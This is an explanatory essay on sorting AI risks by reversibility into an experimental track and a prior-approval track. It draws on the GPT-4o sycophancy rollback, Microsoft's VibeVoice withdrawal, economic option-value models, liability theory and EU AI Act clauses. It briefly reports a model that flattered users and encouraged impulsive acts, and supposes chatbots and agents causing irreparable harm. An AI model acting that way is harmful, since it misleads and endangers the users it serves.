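# Sorting AI Risks by Reversibility: When to Experiment and When to Require Prior Approval

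## Two ways to regulate an AI risk, and why reversibility might decide between them

Governments can regulate a risky technology by letting people use it and dealing with harm when it appears, or by forbidding it until an authority has examined and approved it. A scheme that combines these approaches needs a principle for deciding which one applies to each activity. One candidate is reversibility. Under this principle, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) could experiment under supervision if any harm could be undone, but would need prior approval if it could not. Two episodes from 2025 show the difference between reversible and irreversible harm.

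In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that steer the model. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Checks before launch had not stopped the update. Some expert testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it.

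On 25 August Microsoft published a model that can turn text into up to 90 minutes of speech in up to four voices. According to the project page of Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company then found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose, and it removed the code on 5 September. Microsoft did not describe the misuse there, though it lists impersonation, fraud and disinformation among the model's risks. The removal did little to take the model out of circulation. A larger version disappeared from Microsoft's pages the same day, but AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a third-party mirror of the model family, still offers it from a copy that someone uploaded the day before the removal, and the original licence still covers that copy.

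OpenAI's users had only ever reached the faulty model through OpenAI's servers. Microsoft's users had the file.

### The basic terms

That file holds the model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Users reach a hosted model only through servers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor how people use the model and can restrict it, replace it or switch it off. A weight release publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. The developer can later delete its own copy but cannot control anyone else's, although how much this matters depends on the model and on who wants it.

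It helps to distinguish reversible acts from recoverable harms. An act is reversible if whoever took it can withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew its update. A harm is recoverable if someone can undo its effects, or make them good, within a stated time and at a bearable cost. The two often go together, but not always. OpenAI's rollback did not undo any harm to ChatGPT users who had acted on a bad impulse that weekend with the model's encouragement. In January 2026, Microsoft released the weights of a sister model that transcribes speech into text. Nobody can recall those weights either, but it is much harder to imagine them leading to an irreparable injury.

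After-the-fact correction means what the law and the developer do once harm has appeared: recall, repair, compensation, a penalty or a change of rules. It spares the many products that turn out to be harmless, and it relies on facts instead of forecasts. But it assumes that something is left to repair and that somebody can pay. Under prior approval, the developer submits evidence for an authority to examine, and the activity is unlawful until the authority consents. This can stop a harm before anyone suffers it, but it delays everything that would have been safe and stops only the harms that the examiner thinks to look for. For example, an examiner who read OpenAI's test results in April 2025 would have found them mostly favorable.

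The choice affects compensation as well as timing. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), a study of how lawmakers came to treat AI as a matter of risk management, points out that risk regulation typically does little to compensate injured people. Kaminski also notes that the form lawmakers usually choose for AI lacks the feedback that lawsuits supply. Lawmakers who require prior approval therefore have reason to keep liability in place too, since a permit does not compensate people whom the product later hurts.

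A regulatory sandbox lies between the two methods. A regulator admits chosen participants to a supervised, time-limited trial and relaxes or adapts some rules for them during it. Both the regulator and the participants learn from real use, and the limits on time and scale cap the damage, but only if the trial can end. A sandbox therefore suits a hosted model well but a weight release badly, because downloaded copies keep working after the trial is over.

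### Where the sorting idea comes from

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, which he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, society could still change it easily but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase from the book quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). The standard example was the car. In 1908 its design would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen how it would pollute the air. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but roads, suburbs and whole industries had grown up around the car. Technologies become harder to change because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

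Collingridge thought that attempts to predict better would fail, and recommended making decisions that are easy to correct. By his definition, as reported in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake costs little, and they can remove it quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his practical advice, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. He intended that advice for people who choose and design technologies. Under a two-track scheme, regulators who tolerate ignorance where mistakes are correctable must also decide what to do where they are not.

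History gives some support for sorting risks by reversibility. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with some forty years of later experience and finds it real but far from disabling. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and later cleaned them up, so control lagged behind the technology but on the whole caught up. The article counts this as success only if the delay doesn't lead to sudden collapses or irreversible change in nature. Most of the case for sorting rests on that condition, because late correction has a decent record only where the damage could still be corrected. A bad nuclear accident would leave little to correct, and nuclear power owed its safety record to precautions built in beforehand. It also helped that the danger was confined to a fairly small number of plants with competent operators.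 A hosted model resembles those plants at least in having an operator, whereas published weights are on an unknown number of computers.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached the same point through an argument about the precautionary principle, the family of doctrines under which regulators should act against possible harm before they have proof of it. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) questioned whether the principle gives any useful direction, and accepted only its weak versions, such as the clause of the 1992 Rio Declaration under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions are a problem because precautions carry risks too, including the loss of any benefits from what they forbid.

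In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein used irreversibility to narrow the precautionary principle. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The term comes from finance, where an option is a right, bought now, to decide something in future. A developer who offers a model on its own servers for six months before publishing the weights holds such an option, because it can still withdraw the model during that time or publish the weights at the end. Users lose something by waiting, and whether the option is worth that loss is a question for economics. Sunstein stated a separate principle for catastrophic harm, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. The distinction is useful because many irreversible harms are small.

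Adam Thierer, by contrast, argues in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation* (second edition, 2016) that the law should allow experiments with new technology by default. The reasoning, which owes much to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, is that people learn what is dangerous, and how to make it safer, mostly by trying things, so requiring proof of safety first blocks that learning as well as new products. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer (2022) applies this to AI and prefers lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law to prior approval. The essay adds that precautionary rules can miss unanticipated harms because only use reveals them, and the later GPT-4o update is a fair example.

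Yet in the book Thierer accepts at least a light form of precaution where the threatened harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, citing the restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas. The 2022 essay adds autonomous weapons and, more tentatively, some police uses of profiling algorithms.

People who defend precaution also emphasize reversibility. The Center for Progressive Reform, answering critics in a dispute over offshore oil drilling, objected that cost-benefit analysis assumes technology can reverse every harm. Kolt (2024), writing in the Washington University Law Review about rare and extreme AI risks, wants regulators to keep experimenting with different strategies and also to give worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis. None of these writers proposes prior approval for everything or trial and error for everything.

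The two camps agree less than their shared use of "irreversible" suggests, though. Sunstein's principle applies when regulators do *not* know how large or how likely the harm is. The checklist for precaution in Thierer's book requires harm to be highly probable as well as irreversible, and the book holds that precaution generally makes no sense for distant and improbable harms. Suppose that publishing a model's weights might, with a probability nobody can estimate, help a stranger build a weapon in three years' time. On Sunstein's principle, regulators should accept some loss to keep the power to prevent that. On Thierer's checklist, the harm is not immediate enough and probably not likely enough, so the release goes ahead. (The 2022 essay joins a similar list with "or", which taken literally would make irreversibility sufficient, but nothing else in the essay suggests that it concedes so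 much.) Both camps therefore accept that the case for requiring prior approval is strongest when harm is irreversible, but they still disagree about who must prove what.

### The rule, and what it needs

Stated exactly, the proposal has two branches:

- If the harms that an activity could plausibly cause are recoverable, it goes on the **experimental track**. It may start without full approval, within limits, and the developer and the authorities correct harms afterwards.
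- If any serious harm that it could plausibly cause is not recoverable, it goes on the **approval track**. It may not start until an authority has permitted it.

The rule sorts activities rather than models, so a developer could host a model under the experimental track but need an authority's prior approval to publish its weights.

Nobody can apply those two sentences without a test of whether a harm is recoverable, a body to apply that test, a threshold for doubtful cases, and a way to correct the mistakes that will follow.

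The test is harder to apply than the contrast between OpenAI and Microsoft suggests. Collingridge held that one can judge how controllable a system is without knowing how it will interact with the world. Croy replied that this leaves out whether control is worthwhile, which depends on how bad and how frequent mistakes will be, and so on the world around the system. Each is right about part of the problem. One can largely tell from the system whether an *act* is reversible, by asking who holds the weights, but whether a *harm* is recoverable depends on who uses the model, for what, and how quickly anyone would notice. A test based only on the act's reversibility would be easy to run, but it would require approval for the harmless transcription model while exempting every hosted model, whatever it did to people.

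Somebody has to judge whether a harm would be reversible, and the developer, who usually knows the system best, also gains most from a lenient judgment. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that when nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure pushes the official estimate towards the optimistic end, and overfishing follows even where laws exist to prevent it. An AI developer with a launch date has the same incentive to conclude that a harm would be reversible.

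Even an honest classifier will often be unsure whether an activity's harms are reversible. Under-classification puts an activity with irreversible harms on the experimental track, while over-classification puts one with recoverable or negligible harms on the approval track. The threshold sets how much doubt is enough to require approval, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other. Measurement can't determine where to set it, because that depends on how a society weighs a lost benefit against a permanent injury. Kaminski warns that risk regulation tends to disguise policy choices like this as technical ones, and a threshold buried in a scoring formula would be an example.

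The two errors differ in how easily the authority can correct them. In principle, it can easily correct over-classification by moving the activity to the experimental track when it learns better, but in practice legislators and agencies tend not to revise rules. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that agencies had never updated 68 per cent of US federal regulations and had updated another 17 per cent only once. If the authority under-classifies a hosted model, it can order the service to stop and move it to the approval track, which protects users the model has not yet harmed. For a weight release, that order comes too late, and the authority can only limit what people do with the copies.

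## Working out when waiting is worth its cost

A regulator who delays an activity gives up its benefits in the meantime but can decide later, when people know more. Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, mainly for decisions about land. A government that leaves a valley alone lets later governments choose whether to build a dam there, whereas flooding the valley is permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity to some degree. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

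Keeping a choice open has what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, which is the extra value of not committing yet when you might learn something first. Sunstein's "option" applies the same idea to law. This value does not depend on a dislike of risk, so a regulator who cares only about average outcomes should still count it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Publication brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it causes 120 units of harm in the second period. By the end of the first period, everyone will know whether it is dangerous. Benefits and harms in the second period count as much as those in the first.

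If the developer publishes at once, the benefits are 20 and the expected harm is 12 (a tenth of 120), for a net value of 8. A regulator who considers only publishing now and never publishing will allow it, because never publishing has a value of 0.

But the regulator can also wait one period, giving up the first period's benefit of 10. At the start of the second period it learns whether the model is dangerous and allows publication only if the model is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, slightly more than publishing at once. If the regulator expected to learn nothing, waiting would be worth nothing, because publication in the second period would bring a benefit of 10 against an expected harm of 12 and the regulator would refuse it. Learning adds nothing to the value of publishing at once, because nobody can act on what is learned. The quasi-option value is therefore the whole 9.

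Now suppose the developer can withdraw the model, as it could if it hosted the model itself. It collects 10 in the first period and continues only if the model proves safe, for a total of 10 + 9 = 19. Waiting would lose the first 10 and gain nothing.

The answer changes again if the danger shows only when people use the model. The regulator then learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth 0. A contained trial at a tenth of the scale is worth more, because it brings a benefit of 1 and shows whether the model is dangerous. If the model is safe, the developer then publishes it. This option adds 9, for a total of 10.

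| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once, irreversibly | 10 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 8 |
| Wait, if time reveals the danger | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Release in a form the developer can withdraw | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Wait, if only use reveals the danger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run a contained trial, then decide | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Waiting is worth only one point more than irreversible publication, and small changes in the numbers reverse that. If the harm were 100, immediate publication would be worth 10 and waiting still 9. With the harm at 120, waiting is better only if the probability of danger is above about 9 per cent. Above about 17 per cent, even a regulator who ignored learning would refuse to let the developer publish at once. Quasi-option value therefore changes the decision only between those two figures, and few estimates of AI risk are precise enough to show whether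 a given model falls between them. Publishing at once is also better if society discounts the future by more than 10 per cent per period, or if the trial is too inaccurate. Waiting for a trial that missed the danger one time in five would be worth 7.8, less than immediate publication.

The large gap in the table is between 19 and the other values, so a regulator may gain more by getting a developer to release a model in a form it can withdraw than by getting it to wait. Hosting usually gives users less than publication, since they cannot alter the model or run it privately. But even if hosting brought only half the benefit, a developer who hosted the model in the first period and published it in the second if it proved safe would still produce 5 + 9 = 14.

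### How far the result generalizes

The economist Larry Epstein examined when the prospect of learning favours caution in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980). He compared people who have the same doubts today but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. When the choice is all or nothing, if someone who expects to learn little would rather not commit, someone who expects to learn more would always rather not commit either. This is because further information is useless to someone who has already committed and cannot hurt someone who has not. Waiting is still not always the better choice. In the example, if the harm is 100, publishing immediately is better even when waiting is certain to bring perfect information.

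The choice is less simple when people decide *how much* to commit. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways, knowing that nobody can turn a highway back into a farm. The more the planner expects to learn about the future worth of each, the less land the planner should pave now. Spending wealth is also irreversible, but the prospect of learning more does not always make it best to spend less today. The effect is similarly ambiguous for a firm that must buy machinery before it knows the price of its product.

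Epstein's general condition uses a function J(x, π), the best result still achievable after choosing x in the first period and then coming to hold beliefs π. If the slope of J with respect to x is a convex function of π, better information raises the best x. If the slope is concave in π, better information lowers the best x, and if it is neither, better information can raise or lower it. This is because better information spreads later beliefs further apart, and a convex function has a higher average over points that lie further apart. In the farmland example, x is the land left unpaved and the slope is convex, so better information leads the planner to leave more land unpaved.

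Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) applied this kind of analysis to a product whose consumption may cause damage later. They found that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people set something aside for it. Progress can also weaken the case for prevention now, because people who expect science to help them later have less reason to make sacrifices today.

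Anthony Fisher returned to the question and defended the original result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher 2002). He and his co-authors showed that some of the conditions in this literature are sufficient but not necessary, so the case for caution can hold even when they are not met. They found two real exceptions but thought them probably unimportant in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the result fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another, but it holds wherever information is worth more to those who have kept more flexibility.

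The distinction between all-or-nothing choices and choices of degree is useful for a two-track scheme. Publishing a model's weights is close to all or nothing, so the simple and secure version of the argument for waiting applies. How fast a whole economy should adopt AI is a matter of degree, and a government cannot tell from irreversibility alone whether to speed adoption up or slow it down.

### Precaution can be irreversible too

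A regulator often loses something by acting now instead of waiting, which the discussion so far leaves out. Charles Kolstad, an environmental economist, made this point about greenhouse gases in 1996. Emissions build up in the air and are hard to remove, which is a reason to cut them before anyone is sure of the damage. But a power company that buys equipment to cut them can't get its money back if the damage turns out to be slight, so there is also a reason to wait. The prospect of learning more can therefore favor either acting early or waiting, depending on the numbers.

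An approval track has sunk costs of the same kind. The authority trains examiners and builds secure test facilities, and developers pay for studies that have no other use. In the worked example, waiting is better than immediate publication by 1, so immediate publication would be better if unrecoverable spending were more than 1.

Sunstein accepted that precaution can itself do irreversible harm. If a patient dies for want of a drug that a model would have helped to discover, approving the model later cannot undo the death. The numerical example already counts the first period's lost benefit of 10, but it assumes that the delay does not reduce the second period's benefit. If researchers left in the meantime and that benefit fell from 10 to 8, waiting would be worth 7.2, and the regulator should have let the developer publish.

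So it isn't enough to show that one side of the choice is irreversible. An authority that strictly applied the previous section's rule would consider only whether the activity's harms are recoverable, not whether the harms of delay are. It should consider both, at least where an activity might save lives. Even under Sunstein's principle, it must still compare the size and likelihood of the two losses, as far as they can be estimated.

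### Whether knowledge comes from time or from use

In the example, waiting was worth 9 if people would learn of the danger just by waiting, and nothing if they could learn of it only by using the system. Economists who study AI adoption give nearly opposite advice, largely because they disagree about which of these is true.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. A disaster would damage every sector using the new technology, in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors could not switch back. Society learns about the risk as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

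A planner should switch a sector to the new technology once the extra output from switching exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance that the disaster strikes now, times the chance that the sector then cannot switch back, times the harm from being stuck. The safest sectors therefore switch first, and the others follow slowly at first and faster later.

Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example in which the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent and the disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming is still about 8 per cent. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6, the economy should take about 40 years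 to adopt the new one fully. If the new one grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60. Faster progress makes the best pace of adoption slower because a more capable technology does more damage and because a short delay matters less when the distant future is so rich. Where the damage is small compared with a sector's output, faster progress speeds up adoption instead. The adoption times are only illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

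Firms left alone adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to let sectors with low potential damage choose freely and bar the rest until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised trial and looks more like two tracks. They prove that some version of it always improves on leaving firms alone. A tax specific to each sector would do better if the regulator knew enough to set it. The best tax is proportional to the chance that a sector cannot switch back, multiplied by the damage its firms would otherwise ignore. Since both factors matter, an authority that looked at irreversibility alone would put trivial but permanent harms on the approval track.

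Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models two periods in which the chance of discovering a danger in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If adoption is reversible, the best policy is either full adoption or none. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 per period, with a 30 per cent chance that it also does damage of 40 per period. Under full adoption, society expects to lose 2 in the first period. It continues into the second only if no damage has appeared, so it expects to gain 7 there. Society should therefore adopt AI at once, because the expected gain from learning whether AI is harmful exceeds the expected early loss.

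When adoption is irreversible, the advice depends on the planner's initial expectations. A planner who expects AI to be worth having should hold some of it back, because any that turns out badly will remain in use. A planner who is mildly pessimistic, and would otherwise adopt none, may benefit from adopting a little and learning from it. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests reveal the danger without any adoption. Learning is then no reason to adopt early, and if adoption is irreversible there is often a reason to delay, as Acemoglu and Lensman found.

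Both kinds of harm exist, so neither assumption is right for AI in general. Gans thinks that laboratory tests work well for drugs, building materials and other physical products, but less well when harm depends on how people react. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once everyone uses it. OpenAI's flattering update was a danger of this kind. Tests missed it, and a weekend of use revealed it. But a laboratory can test whether a model writes working attack code without releasing the model.

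An authority can therefore ask of each harm where the evidence would come from:

- If tests would reveal the harm, the authority loses little by requiring them before an irreversible step.
- If only use would reveal it and the developer can withdraw the model, delay buys nothing, and the authority should let use begin and watch closely.
- If only use would reveal it and the step is irreversible, the authority should look for a contained trial that resembles the real thing closely enough. Hosting a model before publishing its weights is one, although it may not show what people would do with weights they can alter.

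Sometimes no such trial exists, and waiting then has no quasi-option value because the regulator will know no more later than now. In the worked example, the regulator would then choose between a gamble worth 8 on average and a certain 0. Someone who cares only about averages would take the gamble, but someone who gives special weight to the worst case, as Sunstein recommends for catastrophes, might refuse it.

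### Whether making developers pay would be enough

Instead of asking permission first, a developer could pay for whatever harm it causes. A developer that expects to pay in full has good reason to take the right amount of care, and to wait or run a trial when that is worthwhile. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the American legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay fully for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

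A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), states most of this mathematically. Suppose a firm spends x on care, leaving a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the firm to minimize x + p(x)h. But a firm with assets y, which faces a lawsuit with probability q if it does harm, minimizes x + p(x) × q × min(h, y). A developer that has assets of $100 million, could cause $10 billion of harm and has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit will therefore weigh the harm as if it were $50 million, 0.5% of the true figure.

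In Shavell's model, the regulator does not know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Regulation is still better than liability if firms have few assets, seldom face lawsuits, or are similarly dangerous. Using both is often best, because the fear of damages leads the more dangerous firms to exceed the standard, and the regulator can therefore set it lower than it would without liability. Liability adds nothing only when that fear is very weak. An authority that examines each application separately would know more about each firm than Shavell's regulator, but its administrative costs would be higher.

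Irreversibility is not one of Shavell's four conditions, and it can lead to a different conclusion than they do. Some harms are permanent but small enough for the injurer to pay for, and liability can deter these well even though the money does not undo them. A model that disrupted a country's payment systems for a week might do damage that is repairable but more than any start-up could pay for. Deciding whether a harm is recoverable therefore requires asking who would pay to repair it and whether they have the money. Compensation is often unlikely when a model's weights have been published, because the person who misuses them may be hard to find and have little money.

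Liability can also reduce innovation. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability.

Developers may also be wrong about the risk. Even Turing Award winners disagree about it. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask how to regulate a developer that sincerely considers its product safer than society does. Making developers pay damages equal to the harm would work if everyone agreed on the risk, but an optimist expects to pay little and releases too much. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance that is higher for more optimistic developers, but then every developer would have a reason to feign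 pessimism.

In their two-stage solution, the regulator allows immediate release if the benefit to users exceeds the expected harm to everyone else. Otherwise it allows a trial, limiting the number of users to balance the information gained from the trial against the harm it might do. After the trial, the regulator either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the policy still works when the developer cannot pay for all the harm. As a voluntary example, Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, under which the AI company Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model only a restricted release in April 2026.

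This comes close to a formal argument for the two-track scheme, but Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so they assume the regulator is right. If developers were right and regulators too fearful, the same policy would hold back useful products. The argument is also weaker because the recommendation has changed. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best result when tests were cheap. Shavell's case for using both methods may hold up better than either version's ranking.

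The third weakness concerns irreversible releases, which the approval track is meant to handle. The two-stage policy assumes that the developer can withdraw the product after the first period. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, and conclude that the regulator should allow a release if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise. This rule leaves out the option of learning more before deciding. In the worked example, it would allow immediate publication, worth 8, although a contained trial followed by a decision is worth 10.

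## Testing whether a harm can be undone

In the worked example, everyone knew which choices were irreversible. A classifying body has to determine this for each activity, and the word "irreversible" is little help. Any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs only forwards, as Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility*. Someone who spends an hour acting on a chatbot's wrong answer never gets that hour back. But people can repair a great deal with unlimited money and a century to do it. An examiner who can choose the timescale and budget can therefore classify almost any activity as either reversible or irreversible.

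The word "irreversible" has several meanings. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. If a developer spends $50 million training a model and then has to scrap it, an economist would call the spending irreversible, although the model has hurt nobody. A doctor would use the same word for a patient who lost a kidney because a model recommended the wrong dose, and most people would think that loss much worse. A two-track scheme exists to prevent losses like the patient's.

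Researchers who rely on the concept of irreversibility often leave it undefined. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, analysed 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of the concept. About three-quarters gave no definition, and nearly a fifth gave no clear timescale. In some articles, "irreversible" described changes that nothing could ever reverse, such as extinction. In others, it described changes that would outlast some period people care about, which can vary widely. For example, two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a political horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

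The economist Aviel Verbruggen gives the most usable definition of reversibility in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013), calling it "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Reversibility in this sense is a matter of degree, and depends on how long the effects last, how much it costs to revoke them, and how well something else could replace what was lost. Whether a replacement is good enough depends on whether people value the thing itself or only what it does. If an AI agent deletes a company's server settings, an equivalent set can replace them, but if it deletes someone's only photographs of their dead parents, other photographs can't.

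A finding that a harm is recoverable should include how long recovery will take, what it will cost and who will pay. For example, someone can check the claim that "the agency can repay everyone it wrongly refused within 30 days, from its own budget, for less than €5 million". The examiner should also specify whose recovery the finding covers, since a month without income that is only a nuisance for one claimant can lead to another's eviction.

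### Withdrawing an act and repairing its effects

Being able to switch a technology off doesn't mean that its harms can be undone. In deep brain stimulation, for example, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a current to a patient's brain. Supporters have called the treatment reversible because doctors can stop the current or remove the device. But a post on BMJ's blogs describes recent criticism of that argument, as researchers learn more about some permanent effects.

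The same two questions arise for AI, and any combination of answers is possible:

| | Effects that someone can repair | Effects that nobody can repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Act the developer can withdraw** | A hosted shopping assistant overcharges customers. The developer corrects it and refunds them. | A hosted chatbot encourages a user in crisis to commit suicide, and the user dies before the developer changes it. |
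| **Act nobody can withdraw** | A developer publishes the weights of a transcription model that mishears names. Users correct the transcripts. | A developer publishes the weights of a model that helps a stranger build a weapon, and the weapon kills people. |

The choice of track depends on whether the harm is recoverable, so the columns matter more than the rows. But being able to withdraw an act still matters because it limits how much harm accumulates. For example, switching off the chatbot after a user's death protects other users, even though the death can't be undone.

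### Five questions, in order

An examiner can establish both things by asking:

1. Who controls the off switch?
2. How many other people hold copies?
3. How long does detection take, compared with how fast the harm spreads?
4. What would repair cost, and who would pay?
5. Could small, repairable harms add up to a lasting one?

The answers to the first three questions indicate how much harm could occur before anyone stopped it, and the answers to the last two indicate how much harm someone would repair. An activity is suitable for the experimental track if the second amount is at least as large as the first.

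The developer of a hosted model can normally shut it off, but the examiner should also check whether the authority has the legal power to order a shutdown and how narrowly it can be targeted. A developer that can disable one function or block one group of users can act on weaker evidence than one that must shut down the whole service.

Copies of the weights matter most, but there are other kinds. The model's answers stay with the people who received them. Users can also ask a hosted model a very large number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 case described below, notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting capabilities from its models in this way. Partial copies of a hosted model may therefore remain after the developer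 switches it off.

If a fault harms *n* people a day, takes *D* days to notice and another *W* days to stop, it harms about *n* × (*D* + *W*) people. OpenAI finished its GPT-4o rollback about four days after it finished the rollout, so a fault that harmed 100 people a day would have harmed about 400 in that time. Quick detection helps in such cases, but it is essential when harm spreads from one victim to the next, as a computer worm does. If 100 machines are infected at the start and the number doubles every day, 1,600 are infected after four days and more than 100,000 after ten.

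The examiner should be sceptical of estimates of *D*. A developer notices quickly when its service crashes, but may take months to learn that the service gives slightly worse advice to people who write in poor English, because each of them sees only one answer and has no other to compare it with.

For the fourth question, the examiner should compare the cost of repair with the developer's assets and insurance, since Shavell's point about firms that cannot pay in full applies here too. If the developer could not pay the full cost, the examiner should get a government or another payer to agree in advance to cover the rest, or treat the harm as unrecoverable.

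The last question is the hardest to answer by examining one system at a time. Suppose a city lets software handle a few more planning applications each year, and could reverse any one of these steps within a week. After ten years, though, the officials who knew how to decide applications have retired, and the city can no longer do the work without the software. This is a small example of Collingridge's problem, and an authority that examined each step separately would approve them all. It needs to review the total change from time to time and set a limit beyond which it treats the next small step as a large one.

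The answers often differ between a system's functions. When they do, the examiner should split the activity, requiring approval for the functions with permanent effects and letting the rest go ahead.

### How European law words the test

Three clauses in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already make legal consequences depend on reversibility. So does the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act.

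| Text | What has to be reversible or irreversible | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 7(2)(i) | Whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" | Whether the European Commission adds a use of AI to the high-risk list, which brings extra duties |
| AI Act, Article 60(4)(k) | Whether people can reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions | Whether a developer may test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox |
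| AI Act, Article 3(49)(b) | A "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | Whether an event counts as a serious incident, which the provider must report |
| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Whether a risk, once it materializes, would be hard or impossible to reverse | Whether the risk has one of the features typical of a systemic risk |

These wordings date from 2024 and 2025. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, so anyone applying the clauses should check the current consolidated text.

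Article 60 concerns whether a decision can be reversed, so a benefits agency could satisfy it by showing that staff can overturn any refusal the software recommends, even if some claimants would lose their homes first. Article 7 concerns whether the outcome can be reversed, which is closer to what a two-track scheme needs, but under it, outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. This prevents a developer from arguing that a lost kidney is correctable. It also treats a brief, fully compensated infringement of a right the same as a permanent one, so an authority that copied the clause would classify too many harms as hard to reverse.

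This part of the definition in Article 3 covers a disruption only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an AI system cut off a city's water for four days and engineers then restored it completely, the disruption would be serious, but this part would not cover it. Another part would cover it if someone died. The Act also requires providers to report a serious and irreversible disruption within two days of learning of it, when they may not yet know whether it is permanent. Reversibility is more useful for deciding what needs permission beforehand than for deciding what to report afterwards.

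The Code comes closest to Verbruggen's approach, because it also counts lasting changes that people could repair only with extraordinary effort or resources. But neither the Code nor any of the three clauses sets a deadline for repair or identifies a payer. An authority that borrowed the wording would have to add both.

### Three systems with a working off switch

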